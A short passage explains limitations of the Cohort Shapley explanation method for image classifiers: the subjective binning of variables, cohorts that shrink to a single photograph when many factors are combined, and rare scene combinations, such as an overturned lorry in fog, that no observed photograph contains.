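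Users also have to decide what counts as similar, such as whether a 20-degree tilt is similar to a 30-degree one. Mase and colleagues consider this more transparent than using another model to define similarity, and cite research in which using more than five or ten groups per variable helped little. Even five groups for each of nine factors would create almost two million combinations. In a collection of 50,000 photographs, the final cohort would often contain only the target, so its "average result" would be a single right or wrong answer.

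Observed photographs can also lack possible but rare combinations, such as an overturned lorry in fog. Cohort Shapley can't estimate how a classifier would handle a scene that no photograph shows. A renderer can produce the scene, but someone must first judge that it could really occur.
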